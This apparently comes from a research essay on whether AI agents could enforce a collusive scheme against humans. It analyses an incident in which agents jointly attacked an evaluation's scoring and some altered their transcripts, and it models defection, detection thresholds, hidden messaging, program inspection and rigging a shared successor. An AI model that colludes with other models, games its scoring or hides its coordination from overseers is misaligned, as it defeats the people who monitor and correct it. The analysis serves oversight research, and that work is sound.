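Every agent could read the messages on the board, but each worked in a separate environment, so its actions were largely private. The agents therefore relied on one another's reports, and for most of the incident they could not be sure who had written them.

Any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had mixed up two names and posted as another agent, which set off a response it had not intended. Another worried that a message might be a deliberate fake. METR found that each name usually belonged to a single agent. METR had the agents' transcripts, and its analysis traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, but the agents had no such record of one another.

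On July 13, more than four days after the board opened, some agents began to sign their messages. Each posted a public key and then attached to each message a code that only the holder of the matching private key could produce. Nineteen agents posted keys that day and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1 per cent of the roughly 63,000 written messages on the board. By then a large share of the agents had stopped running, so most of the cooperation took place without proof of identity.

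A signature shows that the same key holder wrote two messages, but not which agent holds the key or whether the messages are true. It protects only recipients who check it. Some agents checked signatures, but at least one considered doing so, decided that the message looked genuine, and acted on it without checking.

### Ignored requests and silence

The agents developed rules for shared work that let an agent claim a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. The rules sometimes worked. When one agent asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access, another vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped it.

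At other times, agents ignored requests to hold off. One agent found that somebody had changed its team's files despite such a request. In METR's paraphrase, it blamed someone "reckless or malign", but it could not tell which. A threat of punishment may deter a malicious agent but does little to prevent an honest mistake. The agent planned to restore the files and post a veto, which it could do without knowing who was responsible.

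Silence was just as ambiguous. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan with higher stakes than usual, then took their silence as permission. In another case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate waited, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The agent responsible for the file later returned and thanked the teammate.

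The agents could also draw correct conclusions from silence. One agent volunteered for a risky experiment and promised to report the result, but never did. Over the next ten minutes or so, the others concluded that the experiment had permanently disabled it, and its transcript does end right after the experiment. But the board would have looked the same if the agent had abandoned the group.

### Results that agents could check

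When an agent posted a technique, others could try it themselves, and often did. This is a good way to test a claim about how something works, but it shows little about whether an agent has kept a promise. Agents also wrote scripts that posted automatic alerts to the board. Several accidentally set off their own alerts while testing them and had to tell the others that these were false alarms.

METR found a few explicit trades, which made up a very small part of the activity. In one, an agent asked another to help keep a shared file in place and offered to do the same in return. The arrangement included automatic checks that the file was still there and unchanged. These checks accurately showed whether the file was intact, but not which agent had kept it that way. If one agent stopped doing its part, the other's work could keep the file in place, and the lapse might go unnoticed until the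 other stopped too.

### Cooperation without the threat of punishment

METR did not notice any free-riding, in which an agent benefits from the others' work without contributing to it. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a few worked on nothing else, but most shared their discoveries freely. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test and would benefit only the others.

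The group sometimes put pressure on volunteers. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, and it seems to have gone ahead, although METR did not confirm this. The agent that had proposed a different kind of experiment canceled it shortly before finishing its task because it judged the risk too high. To the rest of the group, a canceled experiment could have looked the same as one that failed without sending a result.

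Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. METR describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part, and reports no attempt to punish it. Between three and six agents briefly considered alerting humans, but none tried, so the incident provides no evidence about whether the group could have detected an informer.

It is also weak evidence that agents can enforce a bargain, because these agents had little reason to break one. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their goals were also similar. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, 97 showed interest in the scoring system. One agent's discovery about the scoring could help all the others, and the agent usually lost little by sharing it.

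Even the agents that made sacrifices often gave up little. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, and many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own chances of passing. Many of these agents helped the group just before they stopped running, when they could no longer be punished, so fear of punishment cannot explain what they did. In their recorded reasoning, they often mentioned a wish to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could have contributed.

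The agents' similarity may also have made coordination easier. They often understood messages that seemed too short to METR to make sense on their own, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks. Agents built by different companies might need longer explanations, which would take more effort and give an overseer more to read.

METR reports that its data left out some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere and small parts of many transcripts, and that agents had altered a few entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. The model made errors, and METR warns that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. METR also could not rule out that the model misled the investigators, since it had taken part in the incident.

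These limits matter for the finding on free-riding. None of METR's 12 systematic searches of the transcripts looked specifically for free-riders, though one looked for agents that helped others without a clear benefit to themselves. An agent that quietly did less than its share would also be harder to spot than one that volunteered for a dangerous experiment.

### Recognizing another model

Agents would have less need for signatures if they could recognize one another's writing. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read texts by all ten and had to name the author from a list. The models were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. For the longer texts, almost 98 per cent of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written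 only 40 per cent of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author.

Newer work suggests that models recognize their own output better than earlier studies indicated. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models with further training beyond text prediction respond differently to text they have produced themselves, and can report when somebody else has written the beginning of their answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models tell the difference by comparing the text with their own earlier intentions. But an agent reading another agent's message has no such intentions to compare it with, even if both are copies of the same model.

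Agents could use tools instead. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) note in *Strangers to Themselves* that programs trained to identify which model wrote a text can do so with high accuracy. This could help a group whose members all run on different models. It would have helped little on the July message board, where nearly all the agents were copies of one model and the problem was telling the copies apart.

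An AI agent's beliefs about who it is playing with can change its behavior even when they are false. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of different models contribute points to a shared pool over 20 rounds, and told some of them that they were playing against themselves. When GPT-4o was instructed to put the common good first, being told this lowered its contributions by about two points out of ten. When it was instructed to maximize its own points, being told this raised them by one to three points. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round, all these differences shrank to less than one point. The models could not check what they were told, so an agent that lied about its identity might have had the same effect.

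### Predicting another model

An agent might be able to predict what a partner will do without knowing exactly who the partner is. Such predictions matter under private monitoring because a bad signal is much more convincing to a player who already doubted its partner, as an earlier section showed.

Blandfort and Pawar compared several ways to predict how often 12 models would behave in a certain way in different situations. The nine tests covered traits such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who is wrong. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were no help.

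| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, shown its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| A different model, shown the first model's record | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 |

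A model's account of what it would do is therefore poor evidence, even when the model isn't trying to deceive. It is also too favorable. On tests where a high rate of the tested behavior was harmful, models estimated rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An agent deciding whether to trust a partner would do better to ignore the partner's promises and look at how similar models have behaved.

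That method works only where models behave alike. Other models' behavior predicted well when a model would exploit flaws in its scoring, with a correlation of 0.89. On two tests of whether agents violate a policy while carrying out a task, the correlations were only −0.09 and 0.38. A different model that had seen the agent's record predicted no better on these two tests. Of the nine tests, these two are arguably among the closest to breaking an agreement, so the predictions were weak where cooperating agents might need them most.

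Models may become easier to predict as they improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions about probabilities to predict their decisions, and their decisions to predict their answers. More capable models behaved more consistently across settings, so an observer needed less information about each setting to predict them. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that the most advanced models had better self-knowledge. The two results are compatible because an observer can find a pattern in a model's behavior that the model cannot describe.

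### Telling liars from honest agents

Members of a scheme would also have to judge one another's reports. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play 100 games of Werewolf, in which two secret "werewolves" try to eliminate the other six players, the villagers, before the group votes the werewolves out. After each statement, the other players judged whether it was deceptive, and overall they were right 52 per cent of the time. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no declared winner.

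On average, 60 per cent of listeners flagged a werewolf's statement as deceptive, and 50 per cent flagged an ordinary villager's. If these were the detection and false alarm rates of a public signal in the worked game, symmetric punishment could not support any cooperation, because with a false alarm rate of 50 per cent the detection rate would have to exceed 75 per cent. The comparison is rough, since villagers described many of their own statements as deceptive, often because they had held something back. But listeners also flagged the Seer and the Doctor, two roles on the villagers' side, about as often as the werewolves.

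Agents became slightly better at telling werewolves from villagers as the games went on. Their average suspicion of werewolves rose from 52 per cent to over 60 per cent, while their suspicion of villagers settled at around 45 per cent. Deceptive agents may also be harder to catch than deceptive people, since *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) found that AI players were consistently harder to detect than human players in the deceptive role in Mafia, a similar game.

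Players in these games can observe little about one another except what they say and how they vote, whereas real work often leaves other evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat access. The agents were vulnerable to people who used false identities, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer system showed that it had not. Another agent would have needed access to that system, not just the messages, to discover that the report was false.

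## Whether AI agents could police a joint scheme against humans

Agents in a joint scheme would often have little evidence for checking one another's reports, because they would be hiding that evidence from humans. Whether this would stop them depends on whether they could detect a defection, whether they could punish it, and whether they would need to do either. Debates about AI collusion often conflate these questions. Agents might identify an informer with certainty and still be unable to punish it, because humans had already shut them down. Agents that wanted the same outcome might succeed without monitoring one another.

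### Four ways to betray a scheme

Suppose several AI agents at a company secretly agree to weaken its safety research, gather computing power, and make sure the next AI system serves all their goals. The table lists four ways a member could break the agreement.

| Defection | What the partners could see | When | What it makes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirking | Faint traces in a shared result | Soon | Telling defection from bad luck, and finding the culprit |
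| Keeping resources back | Nothing until the agent uses them | Later | Relying on reports and audits |
| Telling humans in confidence | Nothing until humans act | Too late, or never | Threatening any later punishment |
| Shaping a successor to favor oneself | The successor's behavior | Perhaps after the last chance to respond | Relying on patience, since the gain may be permanent |

Shirking in a sabotage scheme is hard to spot because sabotage has to look like an ordinary mistake. If a safety test works, the partners cannot tell whether the agent responsible did honest work or tried to sabotage the test and failed. If several agents worked on the test, the partners also cannot tell which of them made no attempt at sabotage.

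An agent that withholds resources from its partners might find two security flaws and report only one. Like the lysine producers, it can prove what it has but not that it has nothing else. Its partners may learn of the other flaw only when the agent uses it.

An agent that informs on the others may go undetected, since humans can keep the source secret and continue watching. The other agents may find out too late to punish it, as can happen in a cartel when one member seeks leniency from the authorities.

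An agent that helps to train its successor could bias the successor toward the agent's own goals, and the bias might not show until the successor had enough power to act on it. As with the takeover discussed earlier, patience does not deter an agent from doing this, because the gain could last as long as the successor does.

### How likely detection has to be

The earlier condition for deterrence without false alarms, which assumed a gain of 1, extends to larger betrayals. Let g be the one-time gain, d the probability that the partners notice, and u what cooperation is worth to each member per round. A betrayer whose partners notice loses future cooperation worth δu/(1−δ) today, so deterrence requires

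d ≥ (1−δ)g/(δu).

If g is 20, u is 2 and δ is 0.95, the lost cooperation is worth 38, so the partners must notice at least 20/38, or 53 per cent, of betrayals. The table shows the required detection rate for other gains and discount factors, with u still at 2.

| Gain from betrayal | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 28% | 13% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
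| 20 | impossible | 53% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | impossible | impossible | 51% | 5% |

Very patient agents could deter large betrayals even when detection is poor. But companies often replace their AI models, and a 5 per cent chance of replacement in each round limits the discount factor δ to 0.95.

These figures assume that honest members never look guilty. If a false alarm ends the scheme in 1 per cent of rounds, the required detection rate in the main example rises from 53 to 64 per cent. At 5 per cent, even certain detection is not enough, because the scheme is unlikely to last long enough to be worth protecting. Late evidence causes a similar problem, since even certain detection fails if punishment starts 14 or more rounds after the betrayal.

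### Hiding from humans and from partners

Eric Drexler, an engineer who studies how to use advanced AI safely, has long argued that designers can prevent collusion even among very capable AI systems. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists the conditions that matter.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The others can carry on | The scheme fails |
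| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Most of this fits the theory of repeated games, in which large groups, hidden actions and single rounds make cooperation harder to enforce. Drexler adds that designers have practical reasons to choose the conditions in the right-hand column. For example, several different critics find more errors in a plan than one does, and a system that keeps no memory of earlier tasks gives more stable results.

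The number of systems matters most when one defector can ruin the scheme. If each of 20 members has an independent 2 per cent chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one informs is 33 per cent. If the 20 are copies that all reason alike, the chance may stay close to 2 per cent.

Drexler shows that developers could build systems that resist collusion, but they may not do so. Companies often run many copies of one model and let them keep notes during long tasks. In the July 2026 incident, the agents found ways to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Drexler also assumes that developers can control what information a system receives, even if the system is far more capable than they are.

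Removing repetition may not be enough to prevent collusion either. *On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) describes two AI agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1. If the other agent stops the thief, the thief loses 2 and the agent that stopped it gains 1. Each agent therefore has an immediate incentive to stop the other, but if they meet every day and see everything, both can steal and let the other steal, under the threat that any interference will end the arrangement. An agent that interferes gains 1 once but forgoes 1 on every later day, so the arrangement can last if δ is at least 1/2. If the agents meet only once, they might still collude by making binding commitments, reading each other's reasoning or predicting each other's choices.

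Christiano nevertheless doubts that collusion is inevitable, because whether agents collude depends on how developers train them. Suppose developers train a guard only on the immediate result of each decision. Whenever stopping a theft scores higher than allowing it, training pushes the guard toward stopping it, even if this makes later rounds worse for the guard. Such a guard acts as if its δ were zero, so no threat of future punishment can influence it. Christiano limits the argument to systems of this kind, excluding agents that pursue long-term goals. Training for immediate results might still produce such an agent by accident.

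As with cartels, the records that members use to check on one another can also expose them. Suppose that, in the main example, mutual checks raise the chance of discovery by 3 percentage points per round, and that discovery ends the scheme. The members' effective δ falls from 0.95 to about 0.92, and the detection rate they need rises from 53 to 85 per cent. Checks that catch 70 per cent of betrayals, which would be enough without the added risk, are then too weak. If the added risk is above about 4 points, even checks that caught every betrayal would be too weak.

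Agents could reduce this risk by hiding messages in ordinary text. But the agents reading a hidden message would still need separate evidence that it was true, and they would have to find that evidence without leaving traces.

### Paying agents to inform

Humans can reward members for betraying the scheme. In the main example, a member loses 38 if the scheme ends. If humans shut it down as soon as they hear of it, an informer will want a reward of at least 38. If humans keep the report secret and the partners have only a 10 per cent chance of noticing, the informer's expected loss falls to 3.8, and a reward of that size is enough. Confidential rewards can therefore be smaller, but humans have to let the scheme continue while they watch it.

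Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offers of this kind to AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system expects a more capable one to replace it soon, and the replacement may not share its goals. In return for payment, it could demonstrate its own misalignment, point out security flaws, or reveal the signals one AI uses to tell another to overlook its sabotage.

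A member will also accept a smaller payment to abandon a scheme that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a scheme offers a member a 1 per cent chance of resources worth 10,000. A risk-neutral agent would want a payment of 100 to give up that chance. A risk-averse agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources would accept a certain payment of 1. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research group Forethought, argues that developers should consider training AI systems to be risk-averse, partly because humans could then often pay misaligned ones not to rebel.

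Redwood Research compares an early AI's position to that of someone in a besieged city who is considering betraying it to the attackers. A defender might have to pay a great many people to secure everyone's loyalty, whereas humans may need to pay only one or a few AI systems to prevent an AI takeover. Like leniency for cartel members, the offer could also make the other AI systems doubt that they can rely on one another to stay silent.

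An agent will accept a deal with humans only if it expects them to pay, and it has several reasons to doubt that they will. It cannot own property or sue, and researchers often put AI systems in invented situations, so the offer might be another test. Negotiating would also reveal that it is misaligned, and it would probably not remember the negotiation afterward. Redwood suggests paying the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, and keeping records so that people with better tools can later establish whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

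A long wait makes the payment less attractive. At a δ of 0.95, money that arrives after 50 rounds is worth 8 per cent of its face value. The loss could be smaller for an agent that mainly fears replacement, because a foundation could still spend the money on the agent's goals after the company had retired the agent.

Keeping an informer's report confidential is also hard. If the company uses one AI system to read another's messages, and both belong to the scheme, the informer's partner may be the first to see the report. The company would need a channel that the other members cannot read. It would also have to check each report, since rewards for informing give an agent a reason to invent a conspiracy. People can test a claim about a secret signal fairly easily by sending the signal and seeing whether the monitoring system stops reporting sabotage.

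Humans could also offer a better alternative to the scheme. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that economic rights would let AI systems make many small trades with humans over a long time, giving both sides more to gain from peace than from conflict. In the main example, suppose an expelled member could earn 1 per round through lawful trade. Expulsion would then reduce its payoff by 1 per round instead of 2, and even certain detection would no longer deter a betrayal worth 20.

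### Agents that talk mostly to one another

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, expects AI systems to overcome their distrust because they can negotiate with one another faster and in more detail than with people. The essay compares them to two rival colonial powers that want the same territory. A local tribe offers to help one power trap the other. But the rivals meet far more often with each other than with the tribe and understand each other better. They soon learn of the offer, use it in their own bargaining, and finally make a deal at the tribe's expense, though neither is loyal to the other.

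The comparison explains how hostile parties could agree on terms better than it explains how they would enforce them. Colonial powers could see each other's troops and settlements, whereas members of a hidden scheme might see only messages. AI agents in the Werewolf experiments judged barely half of one another's statements correctly, and faster conversation would not by itself make those statements more reliable. More communication also gives members more opportunities to make side deals. Humans can make offers openly and back them with contracts and courts, which a secret scheme cannot use.

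Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, rejects the idea of setting AI systems against one another once they are capable enough. Yudkowsky expects 20 superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) to cooperate with one another but not with humanity, even if they have different goals. They would coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, which humans could not do reliably.

All 20 would be better off cooperating, but they might still be unable to. Players in a single round of the worked game also need some way to make each one's choice depend on the other's. Yudkowsky's argument therefore relies on the agents' ability to understand code, and it is much weaker for systems that cannot yet do this. He and Drexler disagree largely about whether designers could still limit what very capable systems know and whom they can contact.

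### Inspecting a partner's program

Agents that can read one another's programs may not need repeated play to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting. In the worked game, if both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate, even in a single round. If A instead submits a program that defects, B's program detects the difference and defects too, so A gets 0 instead of 2.

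The programs do not have to be identical. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two DupocBots will both find such a proof and cooperate if they can search through sufficiently long proofs, even though each one's decision depends on what it can prove about the other's.

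Real agents would usually know less about one another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial inspection adds nothing if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but acts differently. Players that don't randomize can then reach only the equilibrium outcomes of the single-round game. An agent that knows only which model its partner runs on has this problem, because two copies of a model can follow different instructions. An agent that tests its partner's behavior has it too, if the partner can tell tests from real situations. Inspection can help when it reveals something about behavior, and Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in simulated prisoner's dilemmas.

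Language models can already understand short programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and still 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Newer models would probably score higher.

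Inspection is less reliable when a program's author is trying to deceive the inspector. Suppose an inspector wrongly approves 12 per cent of harmful programs, and a would-be defector can run the same inspection in private. If the defector writes 20 harmful programs and each has an independent chance of passing, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the defector can then submit that one.

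Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 agents write programs for ten successive matches. Before each match, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. Agents told to deceive put feints into their code but did not earn much more than their opponents. An agent could write a new program after its opponent had read the old one, so inspection provided evidence about past behavior but did not commit anyone to repeating it.

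Finding an agent's goals in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, would be much harder than reading a short program. Even a partner that understood the weights perfectly would need to know the agent's instructions, memory and tools, which also affect its behavior, and to know that the agent would run the version it had shown.

Very capable agents might solve these problems, but humans might then be able to use the same methods, with help from AI systems they trust. Redwood Research expects future tools to reveal the motives of earlier AI systems. Inspection would help a scheme most if its members could understand one another's programs and humans could not, which is the situation Yudkowsky predicts.

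### Building a successor together

Agents could build a new system that serves all of them instead of monitoring one another indefinitely. Ruthenis suggests that they could give it a weighted combination of their goals and hand over all their resources, so that it could divide the gains and prevent conflict. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants to make staples and has to submit a design to another AI that secretly wants to make paperclips. The first AI hides the code for a new superintelligence in the design. The second approves the design because it can see that the superintelligence would divide the universe between the two of them.

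The partners would still have to check the successor before launching it. Suppose two members would receive equal shares, but either could secretly rig the successor to give that member everything. If the other member notices in time, the project collapses and both get nothing. Successful rigging doubles the rigger's share, so the chance of detection must be at least 50 per cent to deter it. With ten equal members, the honest share is only a tenth, so the chance of detection must be at least 90 per cent. Patience does not help, because there is no later round in which to punish.

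Members would be easier to deter if they valued each additional unit of resources less than the last. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of their share, the required detection rate falls from 50 to 29 per cent for two members and from 90 to 68 per cent for ten. Risk aversion can therefore make agents more reliable partners for one another, even though it also lets humans pay them less.

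Ruthenis accepts that members might try to sabotage a joint successor in their own favor, but expects superintelligences to solve this problem at least as well as states manage to agree on treaties, perhaps with help from cryptography. Redwood doubts that early AI systems could control a successor's goals. Even the company that built them would have failed to align them, and they would have to work in secret, with fewer chances to test the result. They might also not know what they would want after more reflection. These obstacles would make it harder for the members to build a fair successor and for any one of them to rig it.

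The members would also need someone to do the checking. An agent that understood less about training than its partners would have to trust their judgment. It could question the successor, but a rigged successor would have good reason to give the same answers as a fair one.

Even a fair successor could later look rigged to one of the agents that built it. MIRI, an AI risk research institute, describes work by Andrew Critch on two players with different beliefs and goals who build a machine to act for both. The machine may have to change the priority it gives each player over time. Suppose A thinks an event is 80 per cent likely and B thinks it is 20 per cent likely. A machine that always divides resources equally gives each of them half. A machine that serves only A if the event happens, and only B if it does not, gives each an expected share of 80 per cent by its own estimate. Both therefore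 prefer the second machine at the start, but whoever lost the bet would later see it working only for the other player and might suspect that player of rigging it.

### Schemes that need no policing

Agents whose goals are similar enough have little reason to betray one another. In the example with two members and a joint successor, suppose each values the other's preferred outcome at 80 per cent of its own. An equal division is then worth 90 per cent of complete success to each, so a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter rigging. If their goals are identical, they need no deterrence, although they may still make mistakes. In July 2026, hundreds of agents with similar goals cooperated with no visible threat of punishment.

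However, copies of the same model do not necessarily share goals. If each copy wants to keep itself running or maximize its own reward, the copies may compete. Redwood also suggests that companies could vary how they train successive models to make them less likely to end up with the same misaligned goals.

Agents that reason similarly might cooperate even without similar goals. Suppose each player in the worked game thinks that, whatever it chooses, the other will choose the same with probability r. If a player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, it expects a payoff of 3r−1 from cooperating and 3−3r from defecting. It will therefore cooperate if r is at least 2/3, even in a single round without monitoring. Ruthenis expects r to be high among superintelligences because better reasoners will become more alike.

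Many decision theorists reject this way of choosing because A's choice does not cause B's. Christiano notes that developers can also influence which kind of reasoning their systems use. Current models may also not be similar enough for it to work. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, other models' behavior poorly predicted whether a given model would violate a policy during a task.

Binding commitments would also make later punishment unnecessary. If agents could place money or passwords under the control of a program that released them only when every agent had done its part, a defector would lose its share automatically. But the program would need reliable evidence of what each agent had done. Proving that an agent transferred a file is much easier than proving that it never spoke to humans or never biased a successor.

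A scheme might also consist of a single coordinated act in which nobody gains by defecting. Suppose ten agents each gain 10 if all of them act, but an agent that acts loses 20 if any other stays out, and an agent that stays out gets 0. Each agent wants to act if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that all the others will. If it expects each of the other nine to act with an independent probability of 95 per cent, the chance that all nine will is only 63 per cent, so it stays out. At 99 per cent each, the chance is 91 per cent, so it acts.

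If the act succeeds with any seven of the ten agents, the chance that enough others will join is above 99.9 per cent even at the lower level of reliability. Such a group would not need punishment or much trust in any particular member. It would still be vulnerable to a single agent that warned humans beforehand.
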